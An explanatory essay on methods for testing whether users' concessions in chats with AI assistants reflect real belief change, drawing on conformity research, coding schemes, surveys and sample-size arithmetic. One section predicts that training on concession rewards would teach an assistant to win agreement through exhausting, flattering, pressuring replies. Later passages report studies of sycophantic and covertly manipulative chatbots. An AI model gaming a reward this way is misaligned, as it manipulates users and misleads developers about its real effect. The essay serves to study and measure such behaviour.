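# Checking Whether Concessions Made to an AI Assistant Reflect Real Belief Change

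## What a concession in a chat can and cannot show

An AI assistant is a program, built on a large language model, that converses with people in writing. People argue with assistants about politics, health, history and other subjects, and sometimes make concessions, which are statements in the conversation that grant a point or give up a position. Concessions are easy to count from transcripts, but the count can overstate how many minds the assistant has changed, because people under pressure sometimes say things they do not believe. Social psychologists have known this since the 1950s, and the methods they developed for detecting it also apply to chats with AI assistants.

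Suppose a user writes that closing a city centre to cars would ruin the shops there. The assistant answers that many customers already come on foot or by bus, and that delivery vans could still drive in before ten. The user objects again, the assistant answers at greater length, and the user writes, "Fair point, you're right." The user may now think the shops would survive, or may only be being polite. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, point to earlier research in which people applied social habits to computers while knowing that they were computers. The user may also be tired of the subject, or may have noticed that agreeing is the quickest way to end the chat. Or the user may have conceded only the point about delivery vans, without changing their opinion about the shops.

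Wardle and colleagues reread conversations with DebunkBot, a chatbot that other researchers had built to argue people out of conspiracy theories. Some of the participants who said they remained unconvinced did so flatly, while others lost patience. One wrote "I can't argue with a computer" and another told the bot to take a hike. A more polite person who was just as unconvinced and fed up might have ended the chat with "you're right", and the transcript would have looked like a success. That would have been a verbal-only concession, one with no matching change in the person's private belief.

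### What a reward for concessions selects

Concessions that are only verbal matter more once a developer trains on them. Developers train modern assistants partly through reinforcement learning. The model produces replies, a scoring rule assigns each reply or whole conversation a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The algorithm uses only the reward, whether or not it measures what the developer intended.

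A concession reward is a training score that rises when the transcript shows the user revising a belief. A developer could adopt one with decent motives, for instance to make an assistant better at correcting medical myths. In the simplest version a second model reads the finished transcript and awards a point if it finds a concession, under coding rules that are themselves easy to get wrong. The average reward is then the share of users who concede, and that share has two parts:

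P(concedes) = P(changed) × P(concedes | changed) + P(unchanged) × P(concedes | unchanged)

The concession reward gives a verbal-only concession as much credit as one that reflects a real change of mind. An example with invented numbers compares two styles of reply, each used with 100 users. In the first style, the assistant argues carefully. 20 users change their minds and 16 of them say so, while 8 of the other 80 concede out of courtesy, which makes 24 concessions. In the second style, the assistant writes at exhausting length, praises the user's open-mindedness and keeps asking the user to accept at least some small, undisputed point. Only 5 users change their minds and 4 of them say so, but 38 of the other 95 concede anyway, which makes 42 concessions. Training on the concession reward moves the model towards the second style, although that style changes a quarter as many minds and nine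 in ten of its concessions are verbal-only. This can happen without any plan to deceive. Some of the replies a model samples will be tiring or flattering, and if those replies draw concessions more readily than good arguments do, training makes them more common.

This is a prediction based on how reward training works. As of December 2026, no published study seems to have trained an assistant on human users' concessions, so there is no measurement of how quickly the problem would appear or how bad it would get.

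The nearest work replaces the human with a second language model. Han, Liu and You (2025), in *ToMAP*, trained small models to persuade a simulated "persuadee" of claims that its instructions told it to oppose. After each of the persuadee's turns the researchers prompted it to rate its agreement with the claim, and with the opposite claim, from 0 to 4. They combined the two ratings into a score

S = 0.5 + (rating of claim − rating of opposite) / 8

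which runs from 0 to 1. When S rose, the reward for that turn was the rise divided by the room left above the old score, so that a move from 0.25 to 0.5 earned 0.25/0.75, or one third.

Plain reinforcement learning on this reward worked on average. One model, built on Qwen2.5-3B, went from shifting agreement by 11.8 points out of 100 to shifting it by 14.6. It improved on all three collections of topics against the persuadee used in training, but got worse on all three against Phi-4, a persuadee not used in training, falling on one of them from 23.2 points to 16.8. It had apparently learned what drew agreement from the training persuadee in particular. A second model, built on Llama 3.2, improved against every persuadee, so this does not always happen. Han and colleagues also found that plain reinforcement learning made the persuader more repetitive late in training, but the repetition largely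 disappeared when they added modules for anticipating objections. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, likewise trained a small persuader against a simulated listener and obtained large gains, though it stayed below the much bigger frontier models.

Neither experiment can show how many concessions are only verbal, because a simulated persuadee hardly has a private opinion to compare with its public one. It produces its rating by continuing the same transcript. When Han and colleagues had human experts read 100 of the conversations and guess the persuadee's rating, the experts were right 78% of the time. That agreement is reassuring about the simulation but is little evidence about people, who can write things they don't believe.

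A reward can also be based on measured belief change instead of concessions in the chat. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used 56,283 conversations with human participants to train a model that predicted belief change, which they measured by survey. During later conversations, this model picked the most promising of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and the persuasive effect of open-source models rose by 2.3 percentage points. Politeness in the chat increases this kind of reward only if it also changes the survey answer. The reward has weaknesses too when used as a training target, but they differ from those of a reward based on concessions.

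### Public compliance and private acceptance

The best-known evidence that people will contradict what they see comes from the psychologist Solomon Asch. In *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (1956), he placed one student in a group, usually with seven to nine others, and asked each in turn to say aloud which of three lines matched a standard line. The others were working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all gave the same wrong answer. The 123 students who faced this majority erred on 36.8% of those trials, compared with 0.7% for students who judged the lines without a majority.

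In a variation, 14 students heard the majority speak but wrote their own answers down. Errors fell to 12.5%, so roughly two thirds of the yielding went away when students no longer had to announce their answers to the majority. When the majority chose the most obviously wrong line, students who erred aloud mostly chose it too, but none of the 14 writers ever did.

The group of 14 was small, and Asch did not regard the difference between speaking and writing as statistically conclusive, though he had little doubt that it was real. He also noticed that all but one of the 14 assumed the experimenter would compare their written answers with the majority's. Their answers were therefore not fully private, and the remaining errors could come from leftover pressure or from students who had really begun to doubt their eyesight. The same flaw bears on any survey about a chat, because how private an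 answer is depends on who the respondent thinks will read it.

Asch's design leaves open what happens to the belief afterwards, which Herbert Kelman studied in *Attitude Change as a Function of Response Restriction* (1953). Seventh-grade pupils listened to a talk in favour of jungle comics and against superhero comics, which most children liked better, and then wrote essays giving their own views. One group had no incentive to agree with the speaker, a second could win one of five film passes by agreeing, and in a third everyone who agreed would get a pass. Kelman measured the children's actual opinions with two questionnaires a week apart, one before the talk and one after. A different adult gave the questionnaires and never mentioned the talk.

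| Incentive to agree | Agreed in the essay | Mean private change towards the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 0.73 |
| A chance of a pass | 68% | 4.52 |
| A certain pass | 80% | 2.56 |

Each questionnaire scored agreement with the speaker from −24 to 24. The change is the second score minus the first, so it could range from −48 to 48. The most certain reward produced the most agreement but only a moderate change of opinion. The difference between 4.52 and 2.56 just misses the usual standard of significance (p < .07), so the reversal is only suggestive. The data do rule out the idea that more agreement always means more change.

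Yet within each group, children who agreed in their essays changed more than children who did not (5.49 against 2.11 in the middle group). Kelman could not tell whether writing the essay had caused the change or whether persuadable children were readier to write it. Even if people who concede change their minds more than people who don't under every set of conditions, the conditions that produce the most concessions may not be the ones that change the most minds. A developer who finds this correlation in existing transcripts therefore can't conclude from it that concessions are safe to train on. Counting concessions also misses people like the children who never fully conceded but still changed somewhat.

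Kelman (1958), in *Compliance, identification, and internalization*, asked whether persuasive messages produce "public conformity without private acceptance" or conformity with acceptance. He distinguished three kinds of influence. Compliance is going along to gain a reward or approval. Identification is adopting a view because of one's relationship to the person who holds it. Internalization is adopting a view because it fits one's own values. In the experiment, Black college freshmen heard one of four recorded interviews about the Supreme Court's 1954 school segregation ruling, with a speaker who came across as powerful, attractive, credible or none of these. The students then filled in three questionnaires. The speaker would be able to see their answers to one. The speaker would not see their answers to another, but was still fresh in their minds when they filled it in. For the last, the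 speaker would not see the answers and was no longer fresh in their minds.

Kelman (2006) recalls in *Interests, Relationships, Identities* that the results matched the theory's predictions. People's agreement with the powerful speaker depended on whether they were being observed, agreement with the attractive speaker depended on whether they had the speaker in mind, and agreement with the credible speaker depended on neither.

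Everything a user writes in a chat is addressed to the assistant, so a transcript is comparable only to the questionnaire that the speaker could see. The pressure to agree with an assistant is presumably weaker than in these experiments, because the assistant has no film passes to give away and the user isn't facing a room of classmates. The old figures don't show how much weaker it is.

### Three measurements outside the conversation

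Researchers can look for evidence outside the transcript by surveying people before and after the chat, surveying them again later, or looking at what they do. The surveys collect private ratings, which are people's ratings of a claim, often from 0 to 100, that the assistant neither collects nor sees. The baseline rating comes before the chat, the immediate rating just after it, and the delayed rating days to months later.

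Suppose the user in the example rates "closing the centre to cars would ruin its shops" at 80 before the chat and 79 after it. The "you're right" was then probably verbal-only. If the second rating were 45 instead, courtesy towards the assistant would be a poor explanation, because the assistant never receives the rating. So would fatigue or a wish to end the chat, because the chat is already over. The survey also names the claim, so the user's answer can't be about the delivery vans instead. The first rating also identifies users who never held the position and were only trying out an objection, which no transcript can reveal. Individual ratings can change for no particular reason, so researchers compare groups and randomly assign some people to a control conversation on an unrelated topic. Before-and-after surveys cannot by themselves rule out politeness towards the researcher, one of the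 effects that psychologists call demand characteristics.

A survey straight after the chat has another limit, as Kelman's design shows. The assistant cannot see the answers, but it is still on the person's mind. The delayed rating addresses this and can rule out a change that lasted only while the argument was fresh. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. The change that faded may still have been sincere, since people forget reasons and hear new ones.

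Behavioural measures, meaning recorded actions such as a donation or a signature, address the worry that people can say anything in a survey without consequence. Someone who gives money or time to a cause is unlikely to be doing it just to be agreeable. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, mentions a recent preprint in which chatbots did better than experienced campaigners at getting people to give money. But a person can donate just to make a persistent chatbot stop, as they can say "you're right" for the same reason, so an action taken later and away from the chat is better evidence of belief than one taken inside it.

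Most of the evidence on all three measurements comes from persuasion experiments, and none of it from assistants trained on concession rewards. Wardle and colleagues note that the typical study is a randomised trial that measures short-term change with surveys before and after. Simon adds that researchers pay the participants to talk with a chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues ran the largest such experiments, with 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. They instructed their models to argue for a fixed position, and participants could stop after two turns but stayed for seven on average.

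Persuasion experiments are good evidence that the measurements work and of how far a conversation typically changes people's beliefs. They are weaker evidence of how often people concede without changing their minds when an assistant has been trained to obtain concessions. Rewarding concessions in training would select for replies that produce these verbal-only concessions, which persuasion experiments don't do. The experiments are therefore more likely to understate than overstate the share of verbal-only concessions with such an assistant.

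## Deciding what counts as a concession

To compare concessions with private beliefs, researchers first have to decide which of a user's sentences count as concessions. On ChangeMyView, a Reddit debating forum, the people whose views are challenged decide this themselves. Users who "accept that they may be wrong or want help changing their view" post an opinion, and others argue against it. A poster whose view changes replies with the Greek letter delta and explains why and how it changed. A program called DeltaBot confirms the delta and keeps a leaderboard of users' totals. *Winning Arguments* (Tan et al., 2016) used deltas to tell successful arguments from unsuccessful ones, counting only those from the original poster.

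A delta shows that the poster publicly declared a change of view and gave a reason, which is more than a bare "you're right" provides. It doesn't show that the poster's view actually changed, because nobody asks posters to rate their opinion privately before or after the discussion. Posters also award the delta in front of the person who argued with them, and some may do it to thank that person for their patience.

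The delta is also binary. *Change My View?* (2026), a later analysis of the same data, distinguishes full reversals from modifications, in which the poster revises or qualifies the view, and from good points that the poster grants without changing their mind. It says the delta almost certainly understates smaller shifts, so it treats its findings as a conservative estimate of how often persuasion happens. But that reasoning accounts only for posters who changed their view slightly and awarded no delta. Deltas given out of courtesy would bias the count upwards, and there is no way to detect them in the forum's data.

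### A coding scheme

Users of an AI assistant don't label their concessions, so someone has to label them afterwards. The scheme below keeps the distinctions between a granted point, a modification and a reversal, and adds categories for bare assent and promises. The examples assume that the user initially believed the claim under test, "closing the city centre to cars would ruin its shops".

| Class | Example | What the user has granted |
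|---|---|---|
| Bare assent | "ok", "sure", "i agree" | Nothing that a reader can identify |
| Granted sub-point | "True, vans could still deliver before ten." | One supporting point, while the claim stands |
| Qualified shift | "Maybe the big shops would cope, but the small ones wouldn't." | A narrower or less certain version of the claim |
| Full reversal | "I was wrong, the shops would survive." | The claim itself |
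| Promise to act | "I'll sign the petition for the closure." | An intention, with or without a change of view |

"Fair point, you're right" is usually a bare assent, because it doesn't identify the point. A coder can reasonably treat the reply as granting a specific assertion if the assistant's last message made only one, but not if it made six.

The coder should record promises in a separate column, since a promise can accompany any of the other classes or none of them. A user who promises to "look into it" has conceded nothing about the shops, and checking whether people keep such promises requires records of what they do. Thanks and goodbyes are not concessions, and neither is "if that's true, I suppose they'd be fine", unless the user also accepts that it is true. When a user gives up the claim and later returns to it, the coder should record both moves but compare the final position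 with the immediate rating, because that rating comes after the last message.

If a concession reward gives one point for any class of concession, an assistant can earn the point by getting the user to type "ok". Giving points only for full reversals would remove that shortcut, but it would also ignore users who partly but sincerely changed their minds.

### Fixing the claim before the conversation

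Researchers should write down the claim before the conversation starts. They need its wording for the baseline rating, and choosing it in advance stops coders from searching the transcript for something the user agreed with. Suppose an assistant makes eight assertions, and an unpersuaded user has a 10% chance of accepting each one, independently of the others. The chance that the user accepts at least one is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. A coder who can choose the claim afterwards would therefore find a concession in more than half of these conversations, even though no user was persuaded.

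In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) fixed the claim while letting participants choose their own topic. Participants described a conspiracy theory about COVID-19 that they believed and the evidence that had influenced them. A language model condensed the description into one sentence. Participants then rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 to 100 and answered whether it captured what they meant. The researchers excluded anyone who called the summary inaccurate or rated their confidence in it below the midpoint.

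Without that exclusion, some apparent concessions come from people who had nothing to concede. Dollman (2025), in *Debunkbot Analysis*, examined data from visitors to DebunkBot's public website. About 6% rated their own conspiracy theory at 0 both before and after the chat. Among visitors who wrote at least 30 characters, ChatGPT judged that 44% had not described a conspiracy theory, though two thirds of those continued anyway. A visitor like this who writes "i agree" may have agreed from the beginning.

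Researchers also need to know which position the user thought the assistant was taking. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) had 304 people rate statements before and after reading an AI-written response, and asked them which position the response took. In a surprising number of trials, people moved away from the AI's position, often because they had misread it. The participants read single responses instead of chatting with the AI, but the same mistake in a conversation could lead a user to sincerely agree with something the assistant never argued.

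In ordinary use, people rarely state a claim before they start typing. A developer could have a language model extract one from the user's opening message without seeing the rest of the conversation. This prevents coders from choosing a convenient claim afterwards, but there is still no baseline rating of the user's belief in it.

### Coding the transcripts

At least two people should code a sample of conversations independently, so that researchers can see how far the labels depend on who assigns them. The percentage of labels on which they agree is a poor guide when a class is rare. Suppose each coder marks 20 of 200 conversations as full reversals, but they agree on only 10 of those. Both reject another 170, so they agree on 180 conversations, or 90%. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

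κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so kappa is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. Raw agreement was as high as 90% only because most conversations obviously contained no reversal, so kappa is worth reporting separately for each class.

A language model can code far more transcripts than people can, but researchers still have to compare its labels with human ones. Ballot and colleagues did this for a simpler task, in which a model decided whether a participant's text described a conspiracy theory. They checked a tenth of the dataset, split evenly between texts the model had accepted and texts it had rejected, and obtained a kappa of 0.73 against human labels. Because of the even split, chance agreement is 50%, so this kappa corresponds to agreement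 on about 86% of texts. Sampling equal numbers from each label is a sensible way to get enough examples of a rare class, but the resulting kappa applies to the balanced sample and is likely to be lower in data where full reversals are rare.

Recognising a concession is probably harder than recognising a conspiracy theory. An assistant may write "so we agree that the shops would survive" when the user has not agreed, and a careless coder, human or machine, may count this as the user's concession. Requiring the coder to quote the user's words for every concession makes this mistake easier to catch. A developer who uses the same model to compute the reward and to check it will miss that model's consistent errors, so the check should include human labels.

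Coders should not see the survey answers. Coders who know that a user's rating fell from 80 to 45 will tend to read "I suppose so" as a qualified shift, whereas they will tend to read it as politeness if they know the rating stayed at 80. Concessions would then appear to track belief partly because the answers had influenced the coding. Transcripts can also reveal the answers. DebunkBot's hidden instructions included the participant's baseline rating, so researchers would have to remove the instructions, and any message in which the bot mentioned the rating, before giving coders the transcript. Coders also should not know which version of an assistant they are reading. To reduce selective reporting, Wardle and colleagues recommend that researchers also preregister how they will sample and code transcripts, which means publishing the plan before looking at the data.

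For each concession, the coder should record whether the assistant asked for it. A user who answers "Yes" to "Does that make sense?" may mean only that they understood. "Would you accept at least that much?" puts more pressure on the user than an open question such as "What do you think now?", and a third request puts more pressure than a first.

In an invented example, 100 chats contain 30 concessions before training, 6 of which follow a request for agreement. After training, 100 chats contain 45 concessions, 30 of which follow a request. The total has risen by half, but the whole increase came from concessions that followed a request, while unprompted concessions fell from 24 to 15. Some users who answered a request might have conceded without one a moment later, so the fall doesn't prove that the assistant's arguments got worse.

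### What real transcripts look like

In the chats Dollman analysed, most of the chatbot's messages ran to more than 400 words, while most of the visitors' messages had fewer than 50. The very short replies were usually affirmations ("yes", "ok", "sure", "i agree") or flat disagreement such as "im not convinced". Visitors' messages also became shorter over the conversation, and many of the shortest final messages were thanks or goodbyes. Typing on a phone explains little of this brevity, because the median message from a desktop computer was only about seven words longer.

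Under this scheme, many of the apparent concessions would count as bare assents to long messages that made many separate claims. They may still have been sincere. After the chat, 61% of the visitors reported less confidence in their theory, 23% reported no change and 17% reported more. But Dollman did not match the short replies to the ratings, so it is unclear from the analysis whether the people who wrote "ok" were the ones whose confidence had changed. The visitors had also chosen to test themselves against a debunking bot, there was no control group, and about a third of those who finished withheld their data.

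*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports the original DebunkBot experiment, which recruited 2,190 people who believed in a conspiracy theory. Coders can misread the first user message in its transcripts. Participants wrote that message before the chat to explain their reasons for the belief, and the software then passed it to the model. It shows what they thought at the start and can't be a response to anything the bot wrote.

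In *'Stupid robot' or 'enlightening, smart technology'?*, Brown, Wardle and Scales (2026) analysed these transcripts again using statistical modelling and a close reading for themes. Wardle and colleagues report from that analysis that resistance was central among the participants most invested in their theory. Some objected to the bot itself more than to its evidence, treating it as gullible or naive. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." A coder should separate objections to the bot from objections to its argument. People who have decided that the bot can't judge evidence have little reason to keep answering its points, and a coder could easily mistake their later silence for acceptance.

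The bot also often used techniques from motivational interviewing, a style of counselling, though its instructions did not ask for them. It asked open questions, affirmed what people wrote and summarised their views back to them. People can answer "yes" to such a summary and mean only "that is what I think". As of mid-2026, Wardle and colleagues knew of no other published study in which people had read persuasion transcripts closely in this way. There also seems to be no published count of concessions by class.

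### Reading silence and assent

People may also stop objecting because they see no point in arguing with a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments, conducted with S. Jung, in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some were told their partner was an AI chatbot and others that it was another participant, but a language model wrote the replies in both cases and was instructed to argue for the opposite of the participant's initial position. Those who thought they were talking to an AI explicitly disagreed less often, used fewer negations and fewer words like "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own side. They were also persuaded more.

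Tomaino's explanation is that people enjoy changing someone's mind but think an AI's mind can't be changed, so they have less reason to argue with it. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as less persuadable than people, and many described its position as hard-coded or denied that it could hold an opinion. Arguing makes people produce reasons for what they already believe, which strengthens the belief, so people who don't argue are easier to persuade. Further experiments support this account. The AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded, or gave them the goal of persuading their partner. It disappeared when participants read a message they couldn't answer.

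A missing objection is therefore weak evidence that the user was convinced, since users may hold back for reasons unrelated to the quality of the argument. It also doesn't show that the user is merely humouring the assistant, because in these experiments the group that argued less also changed more. Coders should record only that the user did not object, and use the private ratings to interpret the silence.

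Other experiments disagree about the effect of the label on persuasion. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found the conversations equally effective whether participants believed they were talking to an AI or a human. In an experiment with 554 participants, Ballot and colleagues found that, compared with a control conversation, belief in health conspiracies fell by 7.9 points more when the chatbot was labelled as an AI and by 13.8 points more when it was labelled as a person. They excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which may have left the more gullible participants in the group told it was a person. Health conspiracies also matter more to people than exercise schedules. Developers can't discount concessions by a fixed amount on the assumption that users are more open to an AI.

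Ballot and colleagues also found no clear difference in counterarguing between the two labels (p = .06). But they measured it by asking participants afterwards whether they had found themselves disagreeing or looking for flaws, whereas Tomaino describes differences in what people wrote. Both results could be true if people think of as many objections when talking to an AI but type fewer of them. Asking users after the chat about objections they didn't raise would help identify those who stopped arguing without being convinced.

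## Measuring belief before and after the conversation

Even a careful coder can record only what a user wrote. To learn what the user believes, researchers collect private ratings of the claim before and after the chat:

1. They fix the wording of the claim.
2. People rate it in a survey, ideally several days before the chat and among questions on other subjects.
3. The researchers randomly assign each person to discuss the claim with the assistant or to have a control conversation.
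4. Straight afterwards, everyone rates the claim again on a page that the assistant cannot see and never mentions.
5. The researchers compare the groups' second ratings, adjusting for the first.

To test an assistant trained on a concession reward, researchers need another group to discuss the claim with the version from before that training. If the group using the trained version makes twice as many concessions but its belief ratings move no further than the other group's, most of the extra concessions are probably verbal-only.

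### The baseline rating

A baseline rating can affect the second one. People who remember their first answer may repeat it to look consistent, and people who notice that a survey keeps returning to one subject may guess what the researchers hope to find. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had people in Britain talk aloud with GPT-4o about whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. The researchers asked only one question about feminism, because several might have anchored people to their first position, and placed it among questions about social media and climate change.

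The Solomon four-group design measures how much asking a baseline question changes the conversation's estimated effect. Researchers randomize both who answers the baseline question and who has the persuasive conversation, which produces four groups. They estimate the conversation's effect separately for people who answered the baseline question and people who didn't, then subtract one estimate from the other. If the conversation lowers ratings by 8 points with a baseline question and by 10 points without one, asking the question reduced the estimated effect by a fifth.

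Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, found about that much shrinkage when they applied the same logic to six short survey experiments with 13,163 American adults. Effects were 20% smaller on average when people had answered the question earlier in the survey (95% confidence interval 11.5% to 28.5%). Asking first also roughly halved the standard error, which measures how much an estimate varies by chance. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, had found little or no bias, but with far fewer people. Jordan and colleagues still recommend asking first in most studies, because a precise estimate that is slightly too small is usually closer to the truth than an unbiased but noisy one. None of their experiments involved a conversation, so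 the shrinkage could be different for chats.

It is also unclear whether taking the baseline days earlier would reduce the shrinkage. Within a single survey, putting more questions between the two ratings did not reduce it. The shrinkage was concentrated among people who could correctly say whether their answer had changed, which suggests that remembering the first answer contributes to it, and people presumably remember less after a week. But the researchers regard this evidence as only suggestive because they had to sort people by a question asked after the treatment.

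This bias makes belief change look smaller and verbal-only concessions look more common. It matters less when comparing two versions of an assistant, as long as it shrinks both versions' measured effects by the same proportion. The order of questions in the baseline survey may also matter, since people who have just written out their reasons for a belief may rate it unusually high. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested this possibility by changing when participants rated the belief.

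### Questions and scales

A single question is quick and draws little attention to the topic, but any one answer contains random error. Averaging the answers to several questions into an index reduces that error. *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes* (Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon, 2017) recommends using such an index together with a baseline survey.

An index can also mislead when its questions cover different claims. In a side experiment for *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instructed a chatbot to speak well of social media's effect on mental health. Compared with a balanced chatbot, it moved a five-question index by 0.17 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). Most of the movement came from two questions about harm, while agreement that social media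 helps people stay in touch hardly changed. If a user had conceded that last point, the index would have seemed to confirm that they had come to believe it, even though the change was mostly on other questions.

Questions used to check a concession should all restate the same claim. For the car-free city centre, a second item could be "Most shops in the centre would survive a ban on cars", which would also identify people who agree with whatever they read. Researchers should report answers to the exact claim separately from the index.

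Scales range from five labelled options, often called a Likert scale, to a slider from 0 to 100. Each step on a five-option scale covers 25 points of the slider, so someone who moves from 80 to 72 will probably tick "agree" both times. With enough people, the five-option scale can still detect a small average effect, because those who start near a boundary will cross it. The slider is better for measuring one person's concession, although someone may answer 70 one day and 75 the next without reconsidering anything.

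A belief rating of 50 can mean that the person finds the evidence evenly balanced or has no idea, so it helps to ask separately how certain they are. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, did this with 488 people who asked a chatbot for advice while it secretly steered them towards a harmful goal. About half of them saw labels exposing its manipulative tactics. Belief moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal without the labels and 3.3 points with them, but confidence rose by about 11 points in both groups. Some of that rise may be regression to the mean, because the researchers directed people to topics on which they had given low ratings. Still, the two questions measured different things. A user who writes "maybe I'm wrong" might keep the belief rating at 80 while confidence drops from 90 to 50, and a survey that asked only about belief would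 wrongly suggest that the concession was empty.

### The control conversation and the second rating

As a control, Frantzi and colleagues had people record their own views on feminism without talking to the AI, rather than have a conversation on another topic. This comparison removes any change that comes from just thinking about the subject, so it isolates the assistant's contribution more narrowly.

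Giving everyone both the persuasive and the control conversation, in random order, works badly for measuring persuasion because the effect of the first conversation can carry over into the second. Suppose the argument changes people's ratings by 10 points and the change lasts through the second chat. People who hear the argument first give the same rating after both chats, a difference of zero, while people who have the control chat first show a difference of 10. The average is 5, half the true effect. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, show that this kind of estimate is off by half the difference in what carries over from each order, and that tests for carryover often fail to detect the problem.

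The assistant should not tell users that a second rating is coming. If it said "so you can put that down as a 30," the private rating would become another concession. The page should ask for the rating before any questions about the assistant, so that people aren't thinking about whether they liked the assistant when they rate their belief.

Asking people whether the chat changed their minds is a poor substitute for measuring their beliefs before and after it. In the experiments by Jordan and colleagues that included such a question, half of the people whose answers had changed reported no change, and another 11% reported a change in the wrong direction. People can also feel persuaded without changing their opinions. Frantzi and colleagues had a language model judge which of their conversations were sycophantic, meaning that the AI flattered users or softened its challenges until they had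 no force. People in those conversations found the AI more persuasive, but their opinions didn't change measurably more than other participants' did. In each group, though, nearly 87% or more of the conversations counted as sycophantic, so the comparison depends on the few that didn't and could have missed a moderate effect.

### Estimating the effect

The usual estimate comes from a regression, which fits this equation to everyone's answers:

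later rating = a + b × group + c × baseline rating + error

Group is 1 for people who discussed the claim with the assistant and 0 for the control group. The coefficient c measures how strongly the baseline predicts the later rating, and b is the estimated effect of the conversation.

Suppose the assistant group's average rating of "closing the city centre to cars would ruin its shops" goes from 71 to 66, and the control group's goes from 69 to 68. The assistant group happened to start 2 points higher. If c is 0.7, it should have finished 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 points higher without any persuasion, but it finished 2 points lower. The estimated effect is therefore −3.4 points. Comparing only the second ratings would give −2, and comparing the groups' changes would give −4.

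Random assignment makes all three methods correct on average, but the regression estimate varies less from study to study. *Statistical analysis of two arm randomized pre-post design with one post-treatment measurement* (2020) proves that regression is never less precise in theory than comparing changes. If ratings have the same variance σ² before and after the conversation, and the correlation between them is ρ, the leftover variance is σ²(1 − ρ²) with regression and 2σ²(1 − ρ) with changes. At ρ = 0.7, these are 0.51σ² and 0.60σ².

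Whichever method researchers use, the result is an average. An effect of 3 points could mean that everyone moved by 3, or that one person in ten moved by 30 and nobody else moved. The second pattern would fit a few people sincerely reversing their position.

### How many people the study needs

*Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment* gives a formula for the number of people in each of two equal groups. With the usual statistical standards filled in, it is:

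n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ²(1 − ρ²) / δ²

- n is the number of people per group.
- 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, in a test that allows for effects in either direction.
- 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size δ.
- σ is the standard deviation of the ratings.
- ρ is the correlation between baseline and later ratings.
- δ is the smallest effect that the researchers want to be able to detect.

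For σ = 25, ρ = 0.7 and δ = 3 points, n = 2 × 7.84 × 625 × 0.51 / 9, or about 555 per group. The value of σ is realistic, since in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) the attitudes of 1,500 people before an AI chat had standard deviations of 25.4 to 26.0 on a 0 to 100 scale. The correlation ρ is harder to guess. It was 0.94 in the control group of Frantzi and colleagues, but those people gave both ratings in one sitting, and a baseline taken days earlier will predict the later rating less well.

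| Correlation ρ | n per group, δ = 1.5 | n per group, δ = 3 | n per group, δ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (same as no baseline) | 4,356 | 1,089 | 272 |
| 0.5 | 3,267 | 817 | 204 |
| 0.7 | 2,221 | 555 | 139 |
| 0.94 | 507 | 127 | 32 |

Halving the effect quadruples the required sample, a bigger change than any plausible error in ρ would cause. If asking first shrinks a 3-point effect to 2.4 points, as the average result of Jordan and colleagues would imply, the study needs 868 people per group instead of 555. That is still fewer than the 1,089 it would need without a baseline. With 20% shrinkage, a baseline reduces the required sample only if ρ is above 0.6.

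Asking several questions can reduce the number of participants needed even further. In the best case, where a person's two ratings differ only through random error and ratings on every question shift by the same 3 points, averaging three equally good questions reduces the 555 participants to about 204. A study with a follow-up has to start with more people, because some won't come back.

Few researchers should run their own Solomon design. By the same arithmetic, they would need about 41,000 people in each of the four groups to detect that asking first had reduced an effect from 3 points to 2.4. It makes more sense to take the estimate from Jordan and colleagues and check whether a conclusion would still hold if it applied.

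### Eight weeks of ordinary use

Most AI persuasion studies measure belief before and after the chat in one sitting. In their main experiment, Velez and colleagues kept the surveys separate from ordinary chatbot use for eight weeks. They then ran a conventional one-sitting experiment on some of the same people, so the two can be compared.

The researchers emailed registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to invite them to use a chatbot platform built for the study. It had web search and voice, and people could import their preferences from the assistant they already used. After giving people four weeks to get used to it, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 participants to one of three groups. The topic was universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone.

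| Group | People | Chatbot for eight weeks | Chat inside the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 1,106 | Unmodified | Impressions of autumn |
| Stealth | 1,422 | Told to argue against the person's view of UBI | Impressions of autumn |
| One overt conversation | 632 | Unmodified | Argued openly against the person's view of UBI |

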